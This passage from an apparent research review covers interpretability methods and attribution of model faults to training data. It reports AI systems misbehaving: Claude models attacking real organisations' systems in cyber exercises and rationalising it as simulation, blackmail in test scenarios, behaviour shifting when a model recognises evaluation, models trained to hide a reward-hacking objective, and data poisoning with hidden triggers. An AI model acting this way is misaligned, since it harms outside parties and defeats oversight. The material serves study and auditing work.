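Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. They believe this one mechanism explains self-repair, whereas Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. The new evidence is too narrow to settle the matter, since it comes from one question-answering task and the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Whichever view is right, a small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a component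 is unimportant.

### When a patch wakes a dormant pathway

Activation patching can activate a unit that is otherwise always zero, though it seems safer than setting values by hand because it uses values from a real run. In the tiny network, $h_2$ is zero in every run, so patching it alone changes nothing. But researchers often patch a direction that combines several units, and this can activate $h_2$.

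Makelov and colleagues patch along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. If the original input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the researcher had patched $h_3$. They call this an interpretability illusion, because the value along the direction differs between the two inputs only through $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, while the patch changes the output through $h_2$, which is normally inactive.

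Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the intended way. On the name-completion task, patching a direction in the layer-8 MLP block reduced the logit gap between the names by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the entire block slightly widened the gap. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so they recommend searching there.

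Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say such directions reflect how networks spread information across units. They also show that the check can reject a correct answer. In the tiny network, $h_3$ carries the signal, but if we remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output, patching what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5.

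Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in the logits still matters, because several components often contribute to the same task. They also found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. That result and the failure of the whole-block patch are better evidence of an artefact than the disputed check.

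Trait vectors can cause the same problem, because they are differences between averages. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network with a unit that is active only when $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ is positive. No natural input activates it. Adding the average difference between two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the input (0, 0, 1, 0) raises this sum from −1 to 0.5. This activates the unit, and the unit alone changes the network's answer.

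It is hard to measure how often this happens in real models, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways, inactive on every test prompt, in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. When they trained DAS on a task about "he" and "she", for most kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successful patches worked through the pathway. Checking how far patched activations lay from natural ones didn't reveal which patches these were, because they were often closer to natural activations than genuine patches were.

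A better test was to hold later neurons within their normal ranges and see whether the effect disappeared. Liu and Chen applied it to the unmodified models and found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside those ranges. This is reassuring about ordinary patching on simple tasks, but the test misses nearly all pathways in which each activation is normal but the combination is unusual.

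### Controls that make a causal claim credible

Ablating random circuits of the same size tests whether the damage is specific to the selected circuit. In the refusal study, ablating random circuits left the log-odds between 4.55 and 4.70, while ablating the selected edges gave −9.73. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth and in how much damage they caused. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

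The equivalent control for steering is another vector of the same length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that a task vector had a normalised effect of 0.824 in a Llama model, while comparison vectors reached at most 0.085. In a Qwen model, the task vector scored 0.544 and three comparison vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665, so the task vector's success there is weak evidence that its effect was specific to that vector.

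Researchers who remove a component also need to test whether restoring it, or keeping it alone, produces the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a circuit of 9,776 edges whose ablation cut the sycophancy score from about 82 to 20. But when they kept only that circuit working, the score was just 27. They needed a circuit of 99,979 edges to keep it at 75.

The final test should use prompts that were not used earlier in the investigation. The trait-vector study used separate sets of questions to compute the vectors, score the edges, choose the circuit's size and evaluate the result. Wu and colleagues criticised another experiment by Makelov and colleagues for training each direction on a single pair of facts, because such a direction may work only for that pair. An investigator with one anomalous prompt can write variants of it and, before starting, set some aside for the final test.

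At least one comparison should use naturally occurring differences between inputs, because artificially changing the activations can miss part of the mechanism. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu searched using the paired instructions and found 50 edges whose ablation lowered sycophancy from 80 to 46, while ablating a random set lowered it to 72. The 50 edges reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the trait coordinate, so a search based on the vector alone could easily have missed them.

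Finally, the test should have the model write complete replies. Two refusal circuits of 10,699 edges had faithfulness scores of 85.6% and 71.1% at the end of the prompt, but they preserved refusal rates of 90.6% and 51.6% when the model generated text. A score based on logits can also change without affecting the answer. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a patch halves the logit difference by lowering the probability of the preferred name from 0.505 to 0.5025, but the model still chooses that name.

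## When does the trail lead back to the training data?

A circuit can show how a model produced a reply, but not why training gave the model that circuit. In the harm-pressure case, Anthropic's researchers found a feature that interfered with attention but never found the training data that put it there. OpenAI traced another, stranger fault back to a training reward without reporting any analysis of circuits.

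### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's models had started using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

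Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found out where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" one included an instruction to use playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or almost 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

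The system prompt explained some of the quirkiness, but the habit seemed to grow with each release, so OpenAI suspected the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI compared replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that didn't, so the task's subject couldn't explain a difference in scores. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creatures higher.

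This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because some of the model's replies were reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate written replies. This made the next model more likely to repeat the habit. The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

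OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as an instruction to the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

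The evidence for this chain is strong but mostly observational, since OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to see whether the goblins went away. A circuit analysis might have found a "creature" feature, and suppressing it might have hidden the symptom, but neither would have exposed the reward, which needed changing before the next model.

### Estimating influence from gradients

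Mentions of goblins are easy to search for, but most faults have no such marker, so investigators need another way to find the examples responsible. Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The direct test is to remove an example and retrain the model, but doing that for every example in a large dataset would take too much compute.

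Gradients offer a shortcut, much as they do for components. A training step on example $z$ moves the model's weights by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss. A first-order Taylor expansion then predicts how that step changes the loss on the bad reply, $z_{\text{bad}}$:

$$\Delta L(z_{\text{bad}}) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(z_{\text{bad}}) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradients of the loss on a training example and on the bad reply are (2, −1) and (1.5, 1), and the learning rate is 0.1. The dot product of the gradients is 2, so one training step on the example lowers the loss on the bad reply by about 0.2, making that reply more likely. Influence functions refine this estimate by using second derivatives to account for the curvature of the loss, but they take far more computation.

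In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Brendan Long and Gonçalo Paulo (2026) trained models to predict lists of random numbers and made a first-order estimate of how far each number pushed the model towards naming, say, the elephant as its favourite animal. They then retrained the original model on the same lists, excluding selected numbers from the loss, and were able to change its favourite animal, so the estimates had predictive value. But the numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs that used the same recipe with a different random seed.

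Real models have billions of weights, which makes these gradients expensive to store and, because each example's effect is spread so thinly, noisy to compare. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, work with activations instead. Their method, RepT, takes the activation vector $H$ at the last token of the prompt, which should summarise what the model has understood, and the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the reply, which indicates how the activation would have to change to make the reply more likely. It joins the two into a signature and compares signatures by the angle between them:

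$$s(z) = [\,H_{\text{last}}\,;\ g_{\text{first}}\,], \qquad \text{score}(z, z_{\text{bad}}) = \cos\big(s(z),\, s(z_{\text{bad}})\big)$$

There is good reason to expect the incoming activation and the gradient at the output to be informative. For a single token passing through a single weight matrix, their outer product is the gradient for the whole matrix. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, about 8,000 numbers determine the nearly 17 million in that gradient.

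Li and colleagues planted bad examples in fine-tuning data and checked how many of the 100 top-ranked examples were planted ones. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, where LESS is a gradient method that corrects for differences in gradient size:

| Planted fault | Share of data | Influence functions | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5% | 5.6% | 42.5% | 99.6% |
| Hidden trigger word | 5% | 5.3% | 8.5% | 99.9% |
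| Silver's symbol given as "Na" | 10% | 34.7% | 17.7% | 93.9% |

Influence functions did about as well as picking at random on the hidden trigger. RepT was also much faster, taking 0.37 hours in one comparison where influence functions took 20. It can score single tokens too, and in the silver example it highlighted "Na" in the training text.

These results are impressive, but the test was favourable because the planted examples shared a distinctive pattern. The score measures similarity, so it doesn't estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining.

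### Predicting faults from preference data

Goodfire did retrain, and the fault it studied was one that nobody had planted. The fault arose in preference training, where each example has a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what DPO would teach a model before they ran the training. They used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs of replies that the research institute Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models.

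They ran both replies in each pair through a partly trained model and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active. They grouped related features into clusters, and grouped pairs whose replies covered similar topics. For pair $i$ and feature cluster $m$, the score $u_{i,m}$ is the share of the cluster's features active in the preferred reply minus the share active in the rejected one. The prediction for a group of pairs $B$ is:

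$$\Delta_{B,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B}[u_{i,m}]$$

Suppose that, in pairs about crime fiction, 10% of the refusal features are active in the preferred replies and 60% in the rejected ones (invented numbers). The score is −0.5. If the average score for other pairs is +0.1, the difference is −0.6, and we'd expect training to weaken refusals on this kind of prompt. We subtract this average because preferred replies are often longer and activate more features of every kind.

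The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared its replies before and after. Their predictions for clusters of features explained 90% of the variation in what changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), partly because some of these prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

One prediction was that DPO would make models more willing to answer harmful requests, and it did in all four models tested, including Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives examples of the preference pairs involved, many of which present a harmful request as fiction. In one, a "rogue AI" in a lawless world has to find a dealer in an illicit substance. The preferred reply complies, while the rejected reply refuses.

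Bhalla and colleagues tried removing such pairs, but reward shaping was more reliable. It subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $s$ the concept's score and $\lambda$ the strength of the correction. The correction raised refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently across the four models and kept much of the improvement in general ability. With a large enough $\lambda$, it can also train a model to do the opposite of what it would have learned from the data, whereas filtering can only remove the examples it would have learned from.

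The clearest figures for changing the data itself come from an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, it complied with harmful requests if the user added a formatting instruction such as a word limit. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri averaged the difference in activations between the complying and refusing replies, then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between their two replies matched it. They changed the data in three ways and retrained each time:

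| Change to the data | Fall in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap preferred and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data written by the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Swapping the labels slightly harmed the model's mathematics, while removing the pairs didn't affect its results on the three general tests. The researchers' ranking worked better at this scale than a gradient method or a language-model judge, at about a tenth of the cost. Changing the data and measuring the effect gives much better causal evidence than a similarity score. Removing 8% of the pairs still left more than a third of the behaviour, which shows how spread out a cause in the data can be.

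Some other faults in Dolci were harder to remove. One cluster of pairs was fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. Even after Bhalla and colleagues filtered out these examples, DPO made the model somewhat more likely to write such stories. They later found a much larger cluster of the same material in the SFT data from the previous stage, and suspect that DPO on related fiction amplified what the model had already learned from it.

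### Why deleting the offending examples often fails

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares production Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and SFT, and finds them remarkably similar on safety tests. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, also from Google DeepMind, reports that deleting the SFT replies that display a bad trait often works surprisingly poorly, even though the first paper's finding makes this the obvious remedy.

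The researchers studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT. It expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the "teacher", the model that had written the replies. The date confusion and blackmail appeared when the replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when the researchers used Olmo's original replies, which came from other models. Distress fell whichever teacher wrote the replies, so it seems to depend more on Gemini's own SFT prompts.

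They then looked for the replies that mattered. For blackmail these were the 540 prompts that led to role-play, and for date confusion the 734 where a reply mentioned a date:

| Replies to the selected prompts | Replies to all other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Present |

The replies to these few hundred prompts were enough to produce the trait, and replacing them removed it, but deleting them had almost no effect. Google DeepMind compares replacing the replies to activation patching, and deleting them to setting an activation to zero. The result resembles deleting one of two attention heads that carry the same signal, because the rest of Gemini's replies still supply the trait.

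Google DeepMind lists seven possible reasons why filters fail. The most mundane is that the filter misses very mild examples and the model generalises from them. Another is that the model infers from thousands of ordinary replies what sort of assistant would write them, and adopts the rest of that character. The fault could also come from the choice of prompts, or from pretraining. The experiments make pretraining an unlikely explanation for blackmail and date confusion, because changing the replies was enough to remove both problems. They don't distinguish between mild examples and an inferred character as the cause.

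Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from text unrelated to that trait. This usually requires both models to start from the same weights, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) repeated the role-play experiment with open models. He trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on replies from Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time in the scenario used. Nemotron's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts left it at 26%, while having a better-behaved model rewrite those replies cut it to 8.7%. The trait did not transfer to a small Qwen base model, whose blackmail rate stayed at 0–1%.

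Conmy's work on censorship suggests that when a swap removes a trait, the good replies may be overriding the cause rather than removing it. A Llama model trained on replies from a Qwen model denied about 35% of documented facts about topics such as Tiananmen, even after a filter had removed the only four of the 20,000 replies that related to China. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers, without removing any of the original data, brought this down to about 5%. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a trait came from the swapped examples.

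The effect of an example can also depend on the other examples in the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, all with a system prompt that said its only goal was to pass the grading script. Afterwards it gave misaligned replies 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that the cheating examples made up 20% of the data, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the contrast taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with that prompt, an effect that someone checking the two sets separately could have missed.

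### Finding a trait that no example displays

Filtering assumes that someone knows which trait to look for. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), ask whether an investigator could discover an inherited trait from the training data alone. They use Phantom Transfer, a set of poisoned and clean datasets in which a teacher's fondness for something passes to a student although the replies never openly mention it. They report that their unsupervised method, GradDiff, can identify the poisoned trait without being given it in advance.

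Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026) gives more detail, but it is a summary written by a language model, so its figures deserve some caution. The four hidden subjects were Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. GradDiff produced the labels US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. A rival method based on differences in activations gave less recognisable labels.

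The team also tested which replies carried the trait by replacing 1% of the poisoned ones with clean versions. Before any replacement, the student mentioned the hidden subject in 63% of its answers. Replacing randomly chosen replies reduced this to 61%, replacing those picked by a language-model judge reduced it to 54%, and replacing those picked by SwapMagic, a new attribution method, reduced it to 31%. If these numbers hold up, about half the effect depended on 1% of the poisoned replies, which the judge mostly failed to recognise.

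British spelling is a fairly obvious signal of fondness for the United Kingdom. Conmy had already suspected that the filters in Phantom Transfer miss ordinary associations, such as London with rain, and GradDiff's labels fit that suspicion. Barlark reports that the methods were slow and expensive, and that the researchers consider the test unrealistically favourable. Each poisoned reply had a clean counterpart for comparison, which a developer investigating a real model wouldn't normally have.

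### What each kind of trail can establish

Only experiments on training can show why a model acquired a fault and whether its successor will have it too. OpenAI could have suppressed mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 indefinitely without learning that GPT-5.5's training data was full of them. Researchers can also study the data before training to find likely faults, as Bhalla and colleagues did when they predicted the loss of refusals.

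Tracing misbehaviour back to the training data requires access that few investigators have. Goodfire needed the individual preference pairs, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipe. Ai2 publishes all of these for Olmo, but most companies keep theirs private. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning data is often unavailable or too large to work with directly, so they train models to describe changes in weights in plain language. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that comparing a model's activations before and after narrow training, even on just the first few tokens of random text, can be enough to reveal what the training data was like. Adding the difference back while the model writes produces text similar to that data.

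Tracing a fault to the training data also explains little about a particular reply. In Anthropic's rigged-tool test, for example, a list of influential training examples would not have shown that one internal pathway had outcompeted another. And an operator can't use the data to stop a fault in a model already in use unless there is time to retrain it.

In a few cases researchers have traced a behaviour to both a model's internals and its training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* studies teacher models whose system prompt gives them a preference, such as a love of owls, and student models that acquire it by training on the teacher's unrelated text. In two open models, the teacher's prompt acted much like a single vector added to its activations. Fine-tuning on the teacher's output gave the student a similar vector, which drove its new preference. A researcher could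 not find the cause by reading the training data, since no example mentions owls, or tell from the vector alone that it came from a teacher.

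## Does tracing work on hidden faults and real incidents?

Researchers could fully trace the preference for owls because they had put it there themselves. Someone investigating a real fault has no known answer to check their findings against. The methods are therefore easiest to test in an auditing game, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another tries to find it.

### Finding faults that someone planted

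Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors, and finally trained it not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just specific habits.

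Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that had its weights and training data worked out the aim, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The successful teams used SAE features, searches of the training data and prompts meant to make the model reveal its aim.

This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data. Someone searching the data can find documents about reward models without looking at any activations.

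Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark, *AuditBench*. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models don't confess to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigates them, so the researchers can give it different tools and count its successes. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts, especially when another model wrote a wide variety of them. Some tools produced useful evidence in separate tests but didn't make the agent more successful.

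Shone and Dunlap's neuron-by-neuron comparison, from November 2026, also tackled planted faults, but it requires the original model.

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. People usually plant them through brief training on one subject, which can leave traces even in the model's activations on random text. They also have a copy of the model from just before that training, and the investigators know there is a fault to find. The difficulty depends partly on how the fault was planted. In AuditBench, the agent found behaviours taught through invented documents more easily than those taught through example conversations, and stronger training against confessing made the search harder. A fault that developed over months of varied training may not come from a single set of documents, and there may be no fault-free version of the model for comparison.

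### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Anthropic used activations to check Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model released in September 2025. The model sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising tests. According to the model's system card, researchers found directions in its activations associated with being evaluated and suppressed them during scenarios designed to elicit harmful acts. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

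The intervention changed only the activations, so the result is causal evidence that the score of 0% depended partly on whatever those directions represent. A developer who relied on the score alone would have been too confident.

But this doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in ordinary use, because the scenarios were contrived and steering can push activations into states that never occur naturally. The directions might also represent something broader, such as suspicion or caution, that would restrain the model in real situations too, and a comparison with random directions couldn't rule this out. The experiment also doesn't show how the model came to behave differently when it recognised a test.

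### Four incidents and a withdrawn diagnosis

In 2026 Anthropic investigated unplanned misbehaviour by several Claude models, which had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve a secret piece of data from a practice network. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

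Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August it found a fourth among transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

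In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, the models regularly called the internet a simulation, so the company concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

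The same reasoning misled one of the company's monitors, a model that checks transcripts for sabotage or reckless behaviour. In the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could see that model's reasoning and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning.

### What the edited reruns showed

To find out what had influenced the models, the researchers edited the text at important points in three of the transcripts and ran the models again. This resembles activation patching, except that it changes what the model reads instead of its activations.

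| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Add evidence that the target is real | The reasoning acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but the rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed at about 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | State plainly that the host is on the public internet | Use of the original method of attack fell to 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Add a record of a years-old business | The model engaged with the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
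| Claude Opus 4.7 | Add a notice that access isn't permitted | This fell to 23%, nearly all of it read-only |
| Internal research model | Make the real company look fictitious | The model backed off in 0% of runs, compared with 5.5% before |

Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages. If the model had attacked only because it took the target for a simulation, evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less often. That evidence changed what the model wrote but did not reduce the attacks. Only an explicit statement that the host was real stopped the original plan, and even then, in 22% of runs, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

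The model could interpret the evidence correctly. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that judgement in its reasoning only three times, for about 1% of its actions. The earlier context seems to have biased its interpretation.

Part of this bias may come from momentum. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the context ended with a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder.

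The researchers also paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Since the answers varied with who the model was told would read them, they can't all be straightforward reports of what it represented about its situation.

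Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. Further evidence that the company was real therefore made no difference, but a notice about permission did. Training models to distinguish real systems from simulated ones might have helped in the other two incidents, but probably not in this one.

The internal research model stopped attacking a company after recognising its name, which at first made it look more responsible, but this outcome was rare. When the researchers replayed that moment many times, for up to ten actions each, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs. This is a good reason to rerun an event many times even when the original transcript seems to explain it.

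These reruns also have limits. They start partway through an attack, so the model may partly be continuing a pattern already in the text. In longer reruns, another Claude model had to make up the tool results.

### What the activations added

Anthropic also used two tools to look for signs that the models' internal states differed from their words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation vector into a paragraph describing what the vector seems to represent. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely a vector resembles the vectors that usually come before a given word.

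In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the T-lens detected words of uncertainty such as "probably" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The model's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation at 234 actions. At 44 of these, the NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt about the simulation.

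The model's answers to the researchers' questions gave a similar hint. In 103 of the 2,430 answers that denied any harm (about 4%), the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalising. One description was "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA may simply have described the text.

Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive. NLAs can invent details, and the T-lens gives only a score for each word. Both tools also read the model's internal state without changing it. If Mythos 5 did represent some doubt about the simulation, testing whether that doubt affected its behaviour would require strengthening it and rerunning the model. So no one has published an audit trail that traces these incidents through internal components whose effects have been tested, and the best causal evidence comes from editing the transcript.

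### Looking for the cause in training

The company then searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Classifiers detected mild forms of it in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes. In the most common form, the model identified that it was breaking an instruction but justified this on the grounds that the tests wouldn't detect it. These rates didn't rise during training, so the training tasks don't seem to have directly encouraged this reasoning.

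A closer match to the incident appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, where the model's reasoning excused reckless or dishonest acts because the environment was simulated. These were mostly computer-use tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The model was right that these environments were simulated. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulated environments may bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

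The best evidence about training comes from an experiment in which researchers took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these tasks, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned its reward by accepting failure. A grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 was worst. The average was 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version trained on the extra tasks.

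Anthropic had tried early versions of these tasks before the release but left them out of the final model, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers that a mistake. The experiment shows that such training can reduce the fault, but not that leaving it out caused the fault, because extra training can suppress a behaviour whatever its cause, as Conmy's honest answers about China did.

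### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A separate incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity exercise. Internet access had been deliberately switched on this time. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model had acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone with no connection to the exercise.

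AISI and Anthropic shared findings as they worked but published separate analyses in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments. During a long task, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary to fit within the model's context window. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the project's maintainer was a real person. They then either let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions.

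With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The behaviour was harder to stop here than in Anthropic's case, where one plain statement was enough to stop the original plan. The position of the information may explain the difference. AISI put its clarifications in the summary, at the start of the context, while Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder quickly lost its effect as the model carried on. But the incidents also involved different targets and methods, so the comparison is loose.

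Järviniemi and colleagues next asked the models whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the replies. In 90% of its replies, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, though many human developers also keep such files. All the invalid arguments supported that conclusion, which would have allowed the task to continue. Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training details.

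Their conclusions are based on transcripts, answers to questions and edited reruns. The first two come from the model under investigation, and the wording of the questions affected the results. They found a gap between words and actions in six of the seven models they compared when they asked whether a real person would be harmed, but the gap was clear in only three when they asked whether the maintainer was real.

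### Why the newer models behaved better

Both bodies found Mythos 5 more willing to attack than any other model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. In September, Anthropic had already explained why it credited training, citing mainly the experiment on extra tasks.

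AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

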